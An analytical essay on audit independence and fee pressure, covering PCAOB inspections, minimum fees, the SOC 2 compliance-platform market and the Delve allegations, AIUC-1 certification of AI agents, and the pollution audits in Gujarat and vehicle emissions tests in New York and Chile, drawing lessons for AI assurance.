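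Inspection results for the Big Four have improved sharply. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion in 26% of inspected Big Four audits in both 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% over the last three of those years. A PCAOB staff report also found improvement across a broad range of firms, according to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026).

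The critique on CLS Blue Sky Blog puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's latest improvement at 1 in 14,000, and notes that the earlier trend pointed to a rate of 14% to 17%. It suggests, as speculation, that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings after firms objected. Firms get 30 days to challenge a draft report, and the board can revise it in private. The four reports all had the same date in 2025, but their dates were spread over nine weeks in 2026.

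The odds rule out luck only if inspectors chose audits the same way each year. Logothetis says the sample is not statistical, so choosing easier audits could produce better results even if no one had improved or interfered. Some real improvement is also likely, since the rate was already falling and Ernst & Young had forecast a large drop after its overhaul. But audit regulators worldwide reported more problems in 2025 than in 2022, and the American figures are now a weaker measure of audit quality than they were when the inspector's approach was more settled. Audit committees can learn more than the public because audit firms may show them the draft findings.

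Logothetis wants inspections to focus on a firm's system of quality control and to use individual audits mainly to check how that system works. He cites Marcum, an audit firm whose rapid growth, regulators alleged, had outpaced its capacity and led to failures across many audits. Inspectors who examined time budgets and staffing across a whole firm might well detect fee pressure that a handful of files would not reveal. But the law keeps many findings about quality control from the public. Logothetis promises to continue reviewing individual files and says he does not intend to make the reports less transparent.

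The quality-control standard behind this plan, QC 1000, takes effect on 15 December 2026. In June the PCAOB proposed dropping several of its requirements, including one for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved an amended version in November (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

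The new strategy also directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm, according to Umesh. That is a sensible use of a smaller budget, but an auditor that skips checks may do no visible harm for years. The PCAOB would then be slowest to punish the kind of misconduct that fee pressure is most likely to cause.

These changes matter for AI assurance because Brundage and colleagues model their proposed "auditor of auditors" on the PCAOB. It would be able to revoke an assessor's accreditation. They also want cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and assessors. An inspector like the PCAOB would be the most useful safeguard to copy, but the PCAOB's recent history shows that a government can weaken such a body without repealing any of the rules it enforces.

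### Minimum fees and minimum hours

None of the three sets of rules contains a minimum audit fee or number of hours. The ethics code comes closest, warning that a fee can be so low that the accountant would find it difficult to do the work to professional standards. But it allows accountants to quote whatever fee they think appropriate and does not treat undercutting a rival as unethical in itself. It also leaves the accountant to judge when a fee is too low, and wanting the contract can bias that judgment.

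Professions that tried to set minimum fees faced antitrust challenges, as the AICPA did over its ban on competitive bids. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a couple buying a house could not find a lawyer who would check the title for less than the local bar association's minimum fee. The US Supreme Court ruled that the fee schedule was price-fixing. Three years later, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable, even where safety was at stake.

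AI evaluators that agreed among themselves on a minimum price could face the same objection, even if their motives were good. Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to a legislature, which can set prices itself or authorise a regulator to do so. The European ban on contingent fees exempts fees that a court or competent authority has set.

A legal minimum fee would still have economic drawbacks. In the earlier example, a repeat audit costs 100 and the normal fee is 103.6. If a regulator set a floor of 115, the auditor's yearly quasi-rent would rise from 3.6 to 15, and the value of keeping the client from 36.4 to 150. The auditor could afford a better audit but would not have to perform one. Auditors who could no longer compete on price might compete by being more agreeable to clients. They would also have more to lose if their other clients left, but Andersen showed that the people handling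 one client may not give that much weight. If automation later cut the cost of an audit to 60, clients would go on paying 115 until the regulator lowered the floor.

In 2019, the European Court of Justice struck down Germany's binding minimum fees for architects and engineers. The court accepted that minimum fees could in principle help protect quality, but found that Germany's could not do so reliably because the country let people without proven professional qualifications do the same planning work. A minimum fee for AI assurance would have the same flaw in a country where anyone can call themselves an AI auditor.

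South Korea has instead tried to influence how many hours auditors work. Under a law passed in 2017, its accountants' institute publishes standard audit hours for companies of different kinds and sizes, as a benchmark rather than a strict minimum. Under the same law, the regulator chooses many listed companies' auditors for three years out of every nine. An auditor can cite the benchmark when a client asks for too large a discount, but the benchmark becomes outdated once software takes over part of the work. Keeping the old standard then preserves unnecessary hours, but if the institute lowers it based on unreliable timesheets, the new standard may reflect skipped checks as well as time saved by software.

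A regulator could avoid that problem by instead specifying which tests an auditor must run, how many of the software's results a person must verify, and what evidence the file must contain. Auditors could then automate as much as they liked and charge whatever clients would pay, and an inspector could check whether they had done the required work.

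## SOC 2 security reports: compliance software, cheap audits and the Delve allegations

Automation has changed the market for SOC 2 security reports more than it has changed company auditing, where it has so far led to a few discounts. It has changed how companies find a SOC 2 auditor, who sets the fee and how quickly everyone expects the work to be done. The SOC 2 market also has no public inspector like the PCAOB, which makes it a closer parallel to AI assurance than company auditing is.

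### What a SOC 2 report is and why sellers need one

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports that the AICPA introduced in 2011. A company that handles other companies' data, such as a cloud provider or a payroll processor, hires an accounting firm to examine how it protects that data. The examination can cover some or all of security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and whether the system processes data correctly. A Type I report gives the accountant's opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

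Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, explains in Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* that state law allows only licensed certified public accountants (CPAs) to perform SOC 2 examinations, which should give as much assurance as a financial audit. She also stresses that a SOC 2 report is not a certification. Two companies can both have SOC 2 reports even though their auditors examined quite different things, so a customer has to read the report to find out what it covers.

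The company and the auditor write different parts of the report. The company describes its system, lists its controls and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The auditor decides how to test each control, records the results and writes the opinion. If the company or its software supplier writes the test results, the opinion is no longer independent.

Companies mostly get a SOC 2 report because large customers ask for one. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, describes procurement teams demanding the report and sales teams rushing to get it. Chio runs a company that sells software for checking suppliers, so he has a commercial interest in doubts about SOC 2, but accountants describe the demand similarly. In the short term, a start-up with a big contract waiting gains much more from getting a report quickly than from learning about its own weaknesses.

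### How compliance platforms changed the audit

Dozens of software companies now sell tools for getting through a SOC 2 examination. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, and Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements*, published in April, describe arrangements in which these companies do much more than supply software. At its most extensive, the process works like this:

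1. The company subscribes to a compliance platform and adopts its standard policies and controls.
2. The platform connects to the company's systems and collects evidence automatically, where staff once sent the auditor dozens of screenshots and spreadsheets.
3. The platform introduces the company to an auditor. Most platforms are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so some have built networks of firms that can. These are often small and sometimes have operations overseas.
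4. The platform sells the examination and its software as a package, sets the auditor's fee and may also set a deadline.
5. The auditor examines the evidence, much of it on the platform, and signs the report.

The second step is an improvement. The third and fourth give the platform control over the auditor's supply of clients. The company being audited still pays, but it may have little say in who does the audit. Wolf & Company's *The Hidden Risks of Low-Cost SOC Audits* says that many low-cost providers charge extra for an auditor from outside their network. Wolf & Company is an audit firm that competes with those networks.

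The platforms advertise results in weeks, or even hours. Changes in price are harder to establish because there appears to be no independent record of SOC 2 fees over time. Pawlicki refers to "exceedingly low flat-rate prices", and Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, says mid-sized accounting firms face "intense fee pressures". Neither gives a figure. SOC2Auditors, a commercial directory, lists 2026 prices of $12,000 to $20,000 for a start-up's Type I report and $100,000 to over $400,000 for a large company's report from a Big Four firm. Those figures come from sellers and cannot show whether prices have fallen.

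*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), by an anonymous customer of the American compliance platform Delve, is the most detailed account from a buyer. The customer recalls that Delve first offered SOC 2 for $15,000, then lowered the price to $13,000 during the sales call. Its salespeople reportedly said at least four times that Delve would lose money at any lower price. When the customer mentioned a competitor, Delve cut the price to $6,000 and added certification to ISO 27001, an international security standard, and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system.

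This is one undated quote from a source hostile to Delve, and nobody outside the deal knows how much of the money went to an auditor. The price is still odd, because spending the whole $6,000 on penetration testing would have paid for 200 hours at $30 an hour and left nothing for the audit. DeepDelver says the company only ever received an automated scan for known weaknesses. Automation can't explain the 60% discount, since the software didn't change during the negotiation. The first price may have included a very large margin, or Delve may have accepted a loss to win the customer. DeepDelver says Delve later quoted more than $40,000 for access to another of its tools.

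### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023. The company promised to use AI to make companies compliant in days, joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and raised $32 million in July 2025. That December, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of its customers, saying that a public Delve spreadsheet linked to their confidential audit reports and that the reports were fraudulent. DeepDelver, who worked for one of those customers and investigated with people at other customers, published a long analysis of the leaked files in March 2026.

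By DeepDelver's count, 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports contain the same sentence about security software on employees' devices. This count is the basis for the most widely repeated claim, that the 493 reports were nearly identical. It is good evidence of a common template, but it does not measure how similar the reports were as a whole, since two reports can share that sentence and differ elsewhere. DeepDelver separately alleges that customers supplied only a signature, a short company description, a network diagram and an organisation chart, and that Delve supplied everything else.

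The 259 Type II reports are more troubling because they include test results. DeepDelver says the tests and conclusions were the same in every one. All 259 stated that the auditor could not test how the company handled changes in key staff because there had been none during the period. If each company independently had only a 5% chance of such a change, the probability that none of the 259 had one would be 0.95^259, or about 1 in 590,000.

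Another control required the company to have insurance against cyberattacks. All 259 reports stated that the auditor could not test this control because there had been no cyberattacks. Anyone who read that page carefully should have noticed that this reason did not fit the control, since an auditor can check an insurance policy without waiting for an attack.

DeepDelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's tests, results and favourable conclusion, although the customer had not yet provided its signature, company description or diagram. If those were the auditor's real findings, someone wrote them before the auditor had a description of the company it was auditing.

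However, the files were drafts. An auditor might start with a template that assumes everything went well and then replace the assumed results with real ones. That would be risky, since it is easy to leave the template's answer in place, but it would not be fabrication. The drafts alone can't show what the auditors did next. DeepDelver alleges that they signed the reports with little or no checking.

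Delve denies wrongdoing, mainly in its *Response to Misleading Claims* and two later statements. In one of the later statements, Delve denies faking evidence or signing audit reports, and says that independent, licensed firms issue the reports. In the other, it accuses DeepDelver of using fabricated claims and selective screenshots, and says that Delve's platform runs more than 600 automated tests.

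| DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of reports came from one template | Companies using standard controls will have similar reports, and the templates come from auditors | The final, signed reports |
| Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before they had reviewed anything | Delve does not prescribe final reports | The auditors' dated working papers |
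| Delve supplied invented evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place | Delve does not produce fake evidence, and its templates are standard across the industry | Records of whether the meetings took place |
| Over 99% of recent customers went to two audit firms | Customers can choose their own auditor | Records of referrals and payments |

Delve's point about standard controls fairly explains similar wording, but not why hundreds of different companies would have identical test results, unless those results were placeholders. If Delve is right that the auditors provided the templates, the auditors are more culpable.

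### What has been established since

Delve's chief executive confirmed the leak and told customers that it did not affect the validity of their reports, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The email that DeepDelver reproduces describes the files as draft audit reports. Both sides therefore agree that Delve exposed drafts, but they disagree about what the drafts prove.

Y Combinator has also cut its ties with Delve, though this does not establish that Delve committed fraud. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that the accelerator had quietly dropped the company. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the split.

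The AICPA says in a notice on its website, *System and Organization Controls*, that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promises to act against any members who broke professional standards and to help state regulators deal with unlicensed firms. The notice contains no conclusion about whether any members broke those standards or any firms worked without a license.

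No court or regulator appears to have ruled on whether Delve or its auditors committed fraud. Chio wrote in May 2026 that the allegations remained unproven. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action but does not identify the case, and a lawsuit alone would not prove fraud.

### Software that collects evidence and software that writes conclusions

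Even if the allegations are true, automated evidence collection did not cause the problem. A program that checks whether every employee's laptop has an encrypted disk gives the auditor better evidence than a few screenshots. DeepDelver complains partly that Delve had too little of this software. According to DeepDelver, many of Delve's connections to other systems were just places to upload screenshots, and customers saved time mostly by accepting forms that Delve had already filled in.

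Writing the conclusion in advance is a different kind of automation, and it doesn't require AI, since a word processor can copy "no exceptions noted" into 259 reports. This saves more time than any legitimate tool could because nobody has to look at the evidence. A customer who knows only the price and delivery date can't tell which kind of automation made the audit cheap.

Auditors have also signed off on poor work without help from a compliance platform. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver points to BF Borgers, an American firm that the SEC charged over audit work behind more than 1,500 company filings. PCAOB inspectors had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 Borgers audits they examined. Better software might make such misconduct cheaper and quicker, but it does not create the motive.

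### The platform's hold over the auditor

The motive is stronger when one platform supplies most of an auditor's clients. In the earlier example of DeAngelo's bond, the auditor had 100 clients, each worth 36.4 in future profits. Hiding one client's problem benefited the auditor only if the chance of exposure was below about 1%.

Suppose 80 of those clients came through one platform, and the platform would move them all to a more agreeable auditor if this one gave a bad report. Giving the bad report would then cost the auditor 80 × 36.4, or 2,912. Hiding the problem would cost it 3,640, but only if someone found out and every client left. The auditor would gain by hiding the problem if the chance of exposure was below 80%.

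That case is extreme, since few platforms would drop an auditor over one critical report, and a platform that wants large customers to accept its reports has some reason to prefer strict auditors. But it shows why a long client list doesn't prove that an auditor is independent if most of the clients came through the same platform. DeAngelo's argument depends on clients deciding separately whether to stay.

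The AICPA's ethics guidance covers this threat. An April article in the Journal of Accountancy warns auditors about relying on one platform for a large share of their referrals, and about contracts that let the platform change the examination fee on its own, make the auditor pay for access to evidence, or stop the auditor from criticising the platform. The auditor is supposed to set the fee using its own judgment. If the platform effectively controls the fee, the auditor may no longer count as independent, and should turn down the work if no safeguard can fix the problem.

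That advice is sound but hard for a small firm to follow. An auditor that refuses a fee of, say, $3,000 because it would not cover the work may lose that client and all future referrals from the platform, which can offer the work to another firm the same day.

According to DeepDelver, a Delve customer worried that its evidence would never pass an audit, and Delve reassured it that none of its customers had ever failed one. If true, that should have worried the customer more, because an audit that hundreds of young companies all pass is probably not very demanding.

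### Customers who want the badge

The third part of the problem is demand. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large customers never looked at the company's SOC 2 report and only recorded that it had one. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) quotes Jeff Brown, a security adviser, who thinks hundreds of companies' apparent acceptance of ready-made evidence shows how far the market had come to value speed over working controls.

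At least one of the audited companies was also at fault. DeepDelver admits that the company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because correcting them would have taken a week. It then used Delve's software to answer a customer's security questions, saw that some of the answers were false, and said nothing.

Some customers looked beyond the report and asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. DeepDelver's company lost several deals because it could not answer honestly. Buyers can therefore punish a company for a worthless report, but only if they ask for the evidence behind it. In this case the company that had bought the report lost business months after the audit, while the auditor seems to have lost nothing.

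Confidentiality makes copied SOC 2 reports harder to detect. A report is normally restricted to people with a reason to see it, so a customer may read one supplier's report carefully and find it plausible. The copying becomes obvious only when someone compares several reports. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman told Journal of Accountancy that with some auditors, any five reports are exactly the same except for the client's logo. A large buyer with many suppliers could compare the reports it already has.

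The platform's control over referrals looks like the most dangerous of the three causes. Careless buyers make cheap reports easy to sell, but an auditor who could survive losing the client may still do the work properly. If the auditor depends on the platform for its business, no independent check remains, and software lets the platform repeat the same failure hundreds of times. This ranking is a judgment based on how the market is organised, and it would be firmer if the auditors' working papers or the platforms' referral terms had been published.

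### What peer review can catch

Linton and other accountants were warning about fast, cheap SOC reports before DeepDelver published anything. By then the AICPA was already exploring a SOC Quality Center, which would give participating firms a mark of quality. It has since issued its ethics guidance and answered common questions about software tools. The AICPA relies mainly on peer review for enforcement. Accountants from another firm check a sample of a firm's work, normally every three years.

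Peer review is weaker than public inspection because the firm under review usually chooses and pays its reviewer. But the AICPA lists SOC 2 work among its "must select" engagements, so if a firm does SOC 2 work, its reviewer has to examine some of it.

In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewers who see timelines that look unreasonable or other warning signs will often pick about five of the firm's engagements, led by different partners. They will then compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably decide that the work did not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to review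 its completed work.

From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact reviewers early when a firm does SOC 2 work. In some cases an expert checks the reviewer's conclusions, which makes it riskier for the reviewer to go easy on a fellow accountant.

Comparing five files should work well against wholesale copying. If a firm has signed 500 reports from one template, comparing any two of them will reveal it. It is much less likely to catch an auditor that skips work on only some engagements. If 5% of a firm's audits are bad and the reviewer chooses five at random, the chance of picking at least one bad audit is about 23%.

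Generative AI could also make the comparison unreliable. A language model can write 500 reports that differ in wording, risks and sample sizes without anyone having tested anything. Reviewers who look mainly for identical text would pass them. To catch such reports, reviewers would have to trace a few results back to the original evidence, for instance by checking whether the insurance policy exists and whether the auditor opened it before signing.

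Some firms may escape peer review for a while. Lema's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* points out that a new firm can tell customers it has enrolled in peer review before anyone has reviewed its work. Lema has a commercial interest here because it sells software for assessing suppliers, but the gap follows from the timing of reviews. An owner could also close a firm before its first review and open another. People who sign reports without a licence are not subject to peer review, and the AICPA can only refer them to state authorities.

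A buyer can check some of this in a few minutes. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) matched 24,041 peer review records to 261 firms that perform SOC 2 audits, so at least some of the information is public. The buyer should still ask how many SOC 2 reports the firm signs each year and how many people do the work. A firm with five examiners that signs 1,000 reports a year has about a day and a quarter of one examiner's time for each report.

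### AIUC-1 and the testing of AI agents

The AICPA is now extending SOC 2 towards AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering that pairs SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of work and became the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched the certification in 2025. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in AIUC-1, on subjects including safety, security, reliability and privacy.

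AIUC-1 involves far more direct testing than SOC 2. According to Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation, the auditor must review the agent's working code, settings and logs. The agent is then tested with thousands of prompts designed to make it misbehave before it can get a certificate. AIUC repeats technical tests every quarter between annual audits.

The repeated tests address a weakness of annual reports. If a fault appears at a random time, an annual test finds it after six months on average, assuming the test can detect it. A quarterly test finds it after about six weeks. Software can run most of these tests, so the client could pay less for the same number of tests. People still have to decide which failures matter, and a low fee could leave them less time to do so.

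Splitting the work between two organisations may also help. Schellman says it collects the audit evidence while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Both would therefore have to miss or hide a problem for it to go unreported, at least where the evidence and the tests overlap. AIUC also sees results from many agents, so it should be able to notice an auditor whose files all look the same.

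But AIUC holds a position similar to a compliance platform's. It owns the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and offers insurance for AI agents. An audit firm needs accreditation to take part, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AIUC. AIUC could use that influence to remove careless auditors, or to discourage strict ones who slow sales. As a young company with investors to satisfy, it has an interest in certifying more agents.

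Insurance could counteract fee pressure. If AIUC has to pay part of the losses when an agent it certified causes harm, approving unsafe agents would lose it money, giving it a stronger incentive to be rigorous than any SOC 2 platform has. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of the loss AIUC passes to other insurers, and on whether the policies cover the failures that the tests are supposed to find.

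Companies with the new AIUC-1 certificate can also add a trustmark to their entries in the public registry of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Some companies already advertise their certificates, including Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, and KPMG, whose American firm had one of its own agents certified. KPMG is also joining the consortium of more than 250 security leaders that helps to shape the standard. Most members appear to come from companies that buy AI products, which should favour strict tests, but firms that need to pass the tests also have influence.

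AIUC-1 therefore improves the evidence more clearly than the incentives. A customer that only looks for the trustmark will learn no more than one that only asks whether a supplier has a SOC 2 report. AIUC could make the mark more informative by publishing how many agents fail on their first attempt and how many lose their certificates after a quarterly test. If almost no agents failed or lost their certificates, buyers would have the same reason for suspicion as a Delve customer who heard that nobody had ever failed an audit.

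## Pollution audits in Gujarat and vehicle tests in New York: changing who pays and fixing the price

A compliance platform can punish a strict SOC 2 auditor by sending its clients elsewhere. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and the pollution regulator ran an experiment that took this kind of power away from factories. They assigned the auditors, set a fixed fee and repeated some of the auditors' measurements.

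### The audits that plants bought

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The scheme had several of the safeguards found in financial audit. Team members needed relevant degrees, and the board had to recertify each team every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could keep the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor for false reports.

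Even so, the reports were not believable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) write in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told them the audits were unreliable. The low fees also suggested this. Plants that disclosed a fee paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. The researchers estimated that an honest audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000.

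Unlike auditors that low-ball, Gujarat's auditors had no early loss to recover, because producing a report with invented readings cost them much less than 40,000 rupees.

### What the experiment changed

The researchers started with 633 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed half of them under new rules. After they removed plants that turned out to be exempt from the audits, 473 remained, 233 under the new rules and 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

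- Random assignment. The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use it.
- Central payment. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a pool that the researchers had raised, enough to cover the average cost of an honest audit and leave a small margin.
- Back-checks. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. They measured the same pollutants in the same places. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class, so they were not competing with the auditors they checked.
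- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and divided the gap by that pollutant's standard deviation, which put all the pollutants on one scale. They then averaged the gaps for water and for air:

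Accuracy score = (average water gap + average air gap) / 2

A score of zero meant a perfect match. Unlike the contingent fees that financial regulators ban, the bonus rewarded auditors for accurate readings, whether or not those readings suited the plant.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning their auditors. They could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

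### False reports and actual pollution

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the small particles in boiler smoke, but 59% of back-check readings were over it. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of back-check readings fell in that range.

Some plants were also much cleaner than their auditors had reported. An auditor who wants to please a client has no reason to overstate its pollution, so these auditors had probably written down a safe number without measuring anything. The old system had therefore damaged both halves of audit quality, since an auditor who takes no readings can't discover a violation.

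Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, with auditors under the new rules placing 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The result is not explained by better auditors volunteering for the new scheme. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules.

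The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network the researchers belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimated reduction also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

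Honest reports reduced pollution where the board was likely to act on them. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the way the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

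### Which parts of the package mattered

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. The sample was too small to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. Without back-checks, auditors could simply keep a higher fee as profit. Auditors who were back-checked but not assigned would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants would prefer to rehire lenient ones.

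The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other new rules, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. That comparison was not randomised, so something else could have changed at the same time. At plants under the old rules, auditors also reported more accurately after a recent back-check there, which suggests that the risk of a repeat measurement affected them.

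The fee increase alone did not cover the added cost of honest auditing. The researchers estimate that taking real measurements added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the fee rose by only 21,000. Even with the bonus, inventing readings was more profitable, since an auditor would save 26,000 rupees and lose at most 17,500 in bonus. These are averages, and some auditors had lower costs. But for a typical auditor, something else must have made honesty worthwhile, most likely the fear of losing future work.

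### What Gujarat kept

The board approved the reforms in 2012 and introduced random assignment and set fees across the state in 2015. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, officials were still reviewing the reports themselves in 2019, and on-site back-checks had not begun. Gujarat therefore lacked the checks that would show whether the other reforms were working.

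The blogger gulzar05 (2017), in *The plumbing of third party audits*, argued that checking the auditors as well as the plants demands too much of weak public bodies. Committed researchers supervised the back-checks in the experiment, and an understaffed regulator could not easily do the same. Gujarat's experience supports that criticism. But gulzar05 also thought it obvious that third-party audits reduce pollution, even though Gujarat had required them for 13 years before the experiment without getting reliable reports.

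Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered the model but made no changes. India's national rules of 2025 provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that companies can also hire their own auditors to check their compliance.

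### A fixed price with a free choice of tester

New York State fixes the price of a vehicle emissions test but lets drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers a period when a test cost about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere in the state. Garages could not compete on price. They could offer a shorter wait or a cleaner waiting room, but most drivers mainly wanted to pass.

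The test was worth little to a garage compared with the repairs a loyal customer might buy. Servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year. The garage was in much the same position as an auditor that hopes to sell consulting to its client.

The researchers analysed all 28 million computer-based emissions tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. They compared pass rates at facilities with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, controlling for area, year, and each car's mileage, age, make and model. On average, 93% of cars passed. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, so slightly more than one in 100 cars that would have failed were passed instead. The researchers estimated that competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four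 years.

Several comparisons suggest that cheating caused the increase:

- Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles did not pass more of them when other facilities were nearby.
- The effect appeared in cars built before 2001 and almost disappeared in newer ones. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes, but its computer then needs time to repeat its self-checks. The state allowed older cars to take the test with two of these checks incomplete and newer cars with only one, so older cars were easier to pass dishonestly.
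- Competition had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages.

Bennett and colleagues' figures only partly support their further conclusion that new garages led the race to the bottom. New garages responded more strongly to each rival than established garages did, but their starting pass rate was almost one percentage point lower. They would need at least five nearby rivals to become the more lenient group, and the average was 1.6.

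The study cannot prove that competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open. But other evidence also points to manipulated tests. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

A higher fixed price did not seem to help. Near the boundary between New York's two price zones, the researchers found no clear difference in how garages responded to competition. The state made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks in 2010, at least one per facility. It revoked 66 licences, under 1% of facilities, so a garage that passed a few cars that should have failed had little reason to expect to lose its licence.

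### Why the first rival matters most

The effect in New York may have been small because garages there already faced a lot of competition. In Chile, the government caps the price of vehicle inspections and decides how many firms may operate in each local market, and about half of these markets have only one. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studied more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles there. When a new competitor entered a market, the chance of passing the full inspection at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The chance of passing the emissions part rose from 90% to about 95%, so existing firms rejected about half as many polluting cars as before.

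The change was largest where a single firm gained its first rival. When the researchers applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several competitors, they found almost no effect.

Inspections also became 26% shorter, which could mean better service or less checking. Local air pollution rose by about 20%. Some of that rise may have had other causes, because the government mostly added firms where the number of vehicles was growing.

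Barahona and colleagues use a model to explain why two firms might both cheat even though both would earn more if both were honest. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two stations charge a fixed $30 and share 90 drivers. A station that passes every car expects to pay an average of $6 per car in penalties. If only one station does this, 60 drivers go there and the other 30 choose the honest station for its shorter queue.

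| | Station A earns | Station B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 45 × $30 = $1,350 | 45 × $30 = $1,350 |
| A lenient, B honest | 60 × $24 = $1,440 | 30 × $30 = $900 |
| Both lenient | 45 × $24 = $1,080 | 45 × $24 = $1,080 |

Each station does better by being lenient, whatever the other does, so both end up with $1,080 instead of $1,350. To keep both honest, the expected penalty would have to exceed $7.50 per car. If the regulator doubled the price to $60, the expected penalty would have to exceed $15, because each extra customer would be worth more. A higher price also makes a licence more valuable, but that deters only a station that thinks it might lose it.

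If the regulator assigned 45 drivers to each station, leniency would bring in no extra customers and would still cost $6 per car. But drivers could offer bribes, and a station could save time by not testing properly, so assignment works best with back-checks.

| | Who chose the tester | Price | Check on the tester | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | Plant | Negotiated | Very little | 29% of readings falsely reported as within the limit |
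| New York | Driver | Fixed | At least one state check a year | Slightly more passes with each nearby rival |
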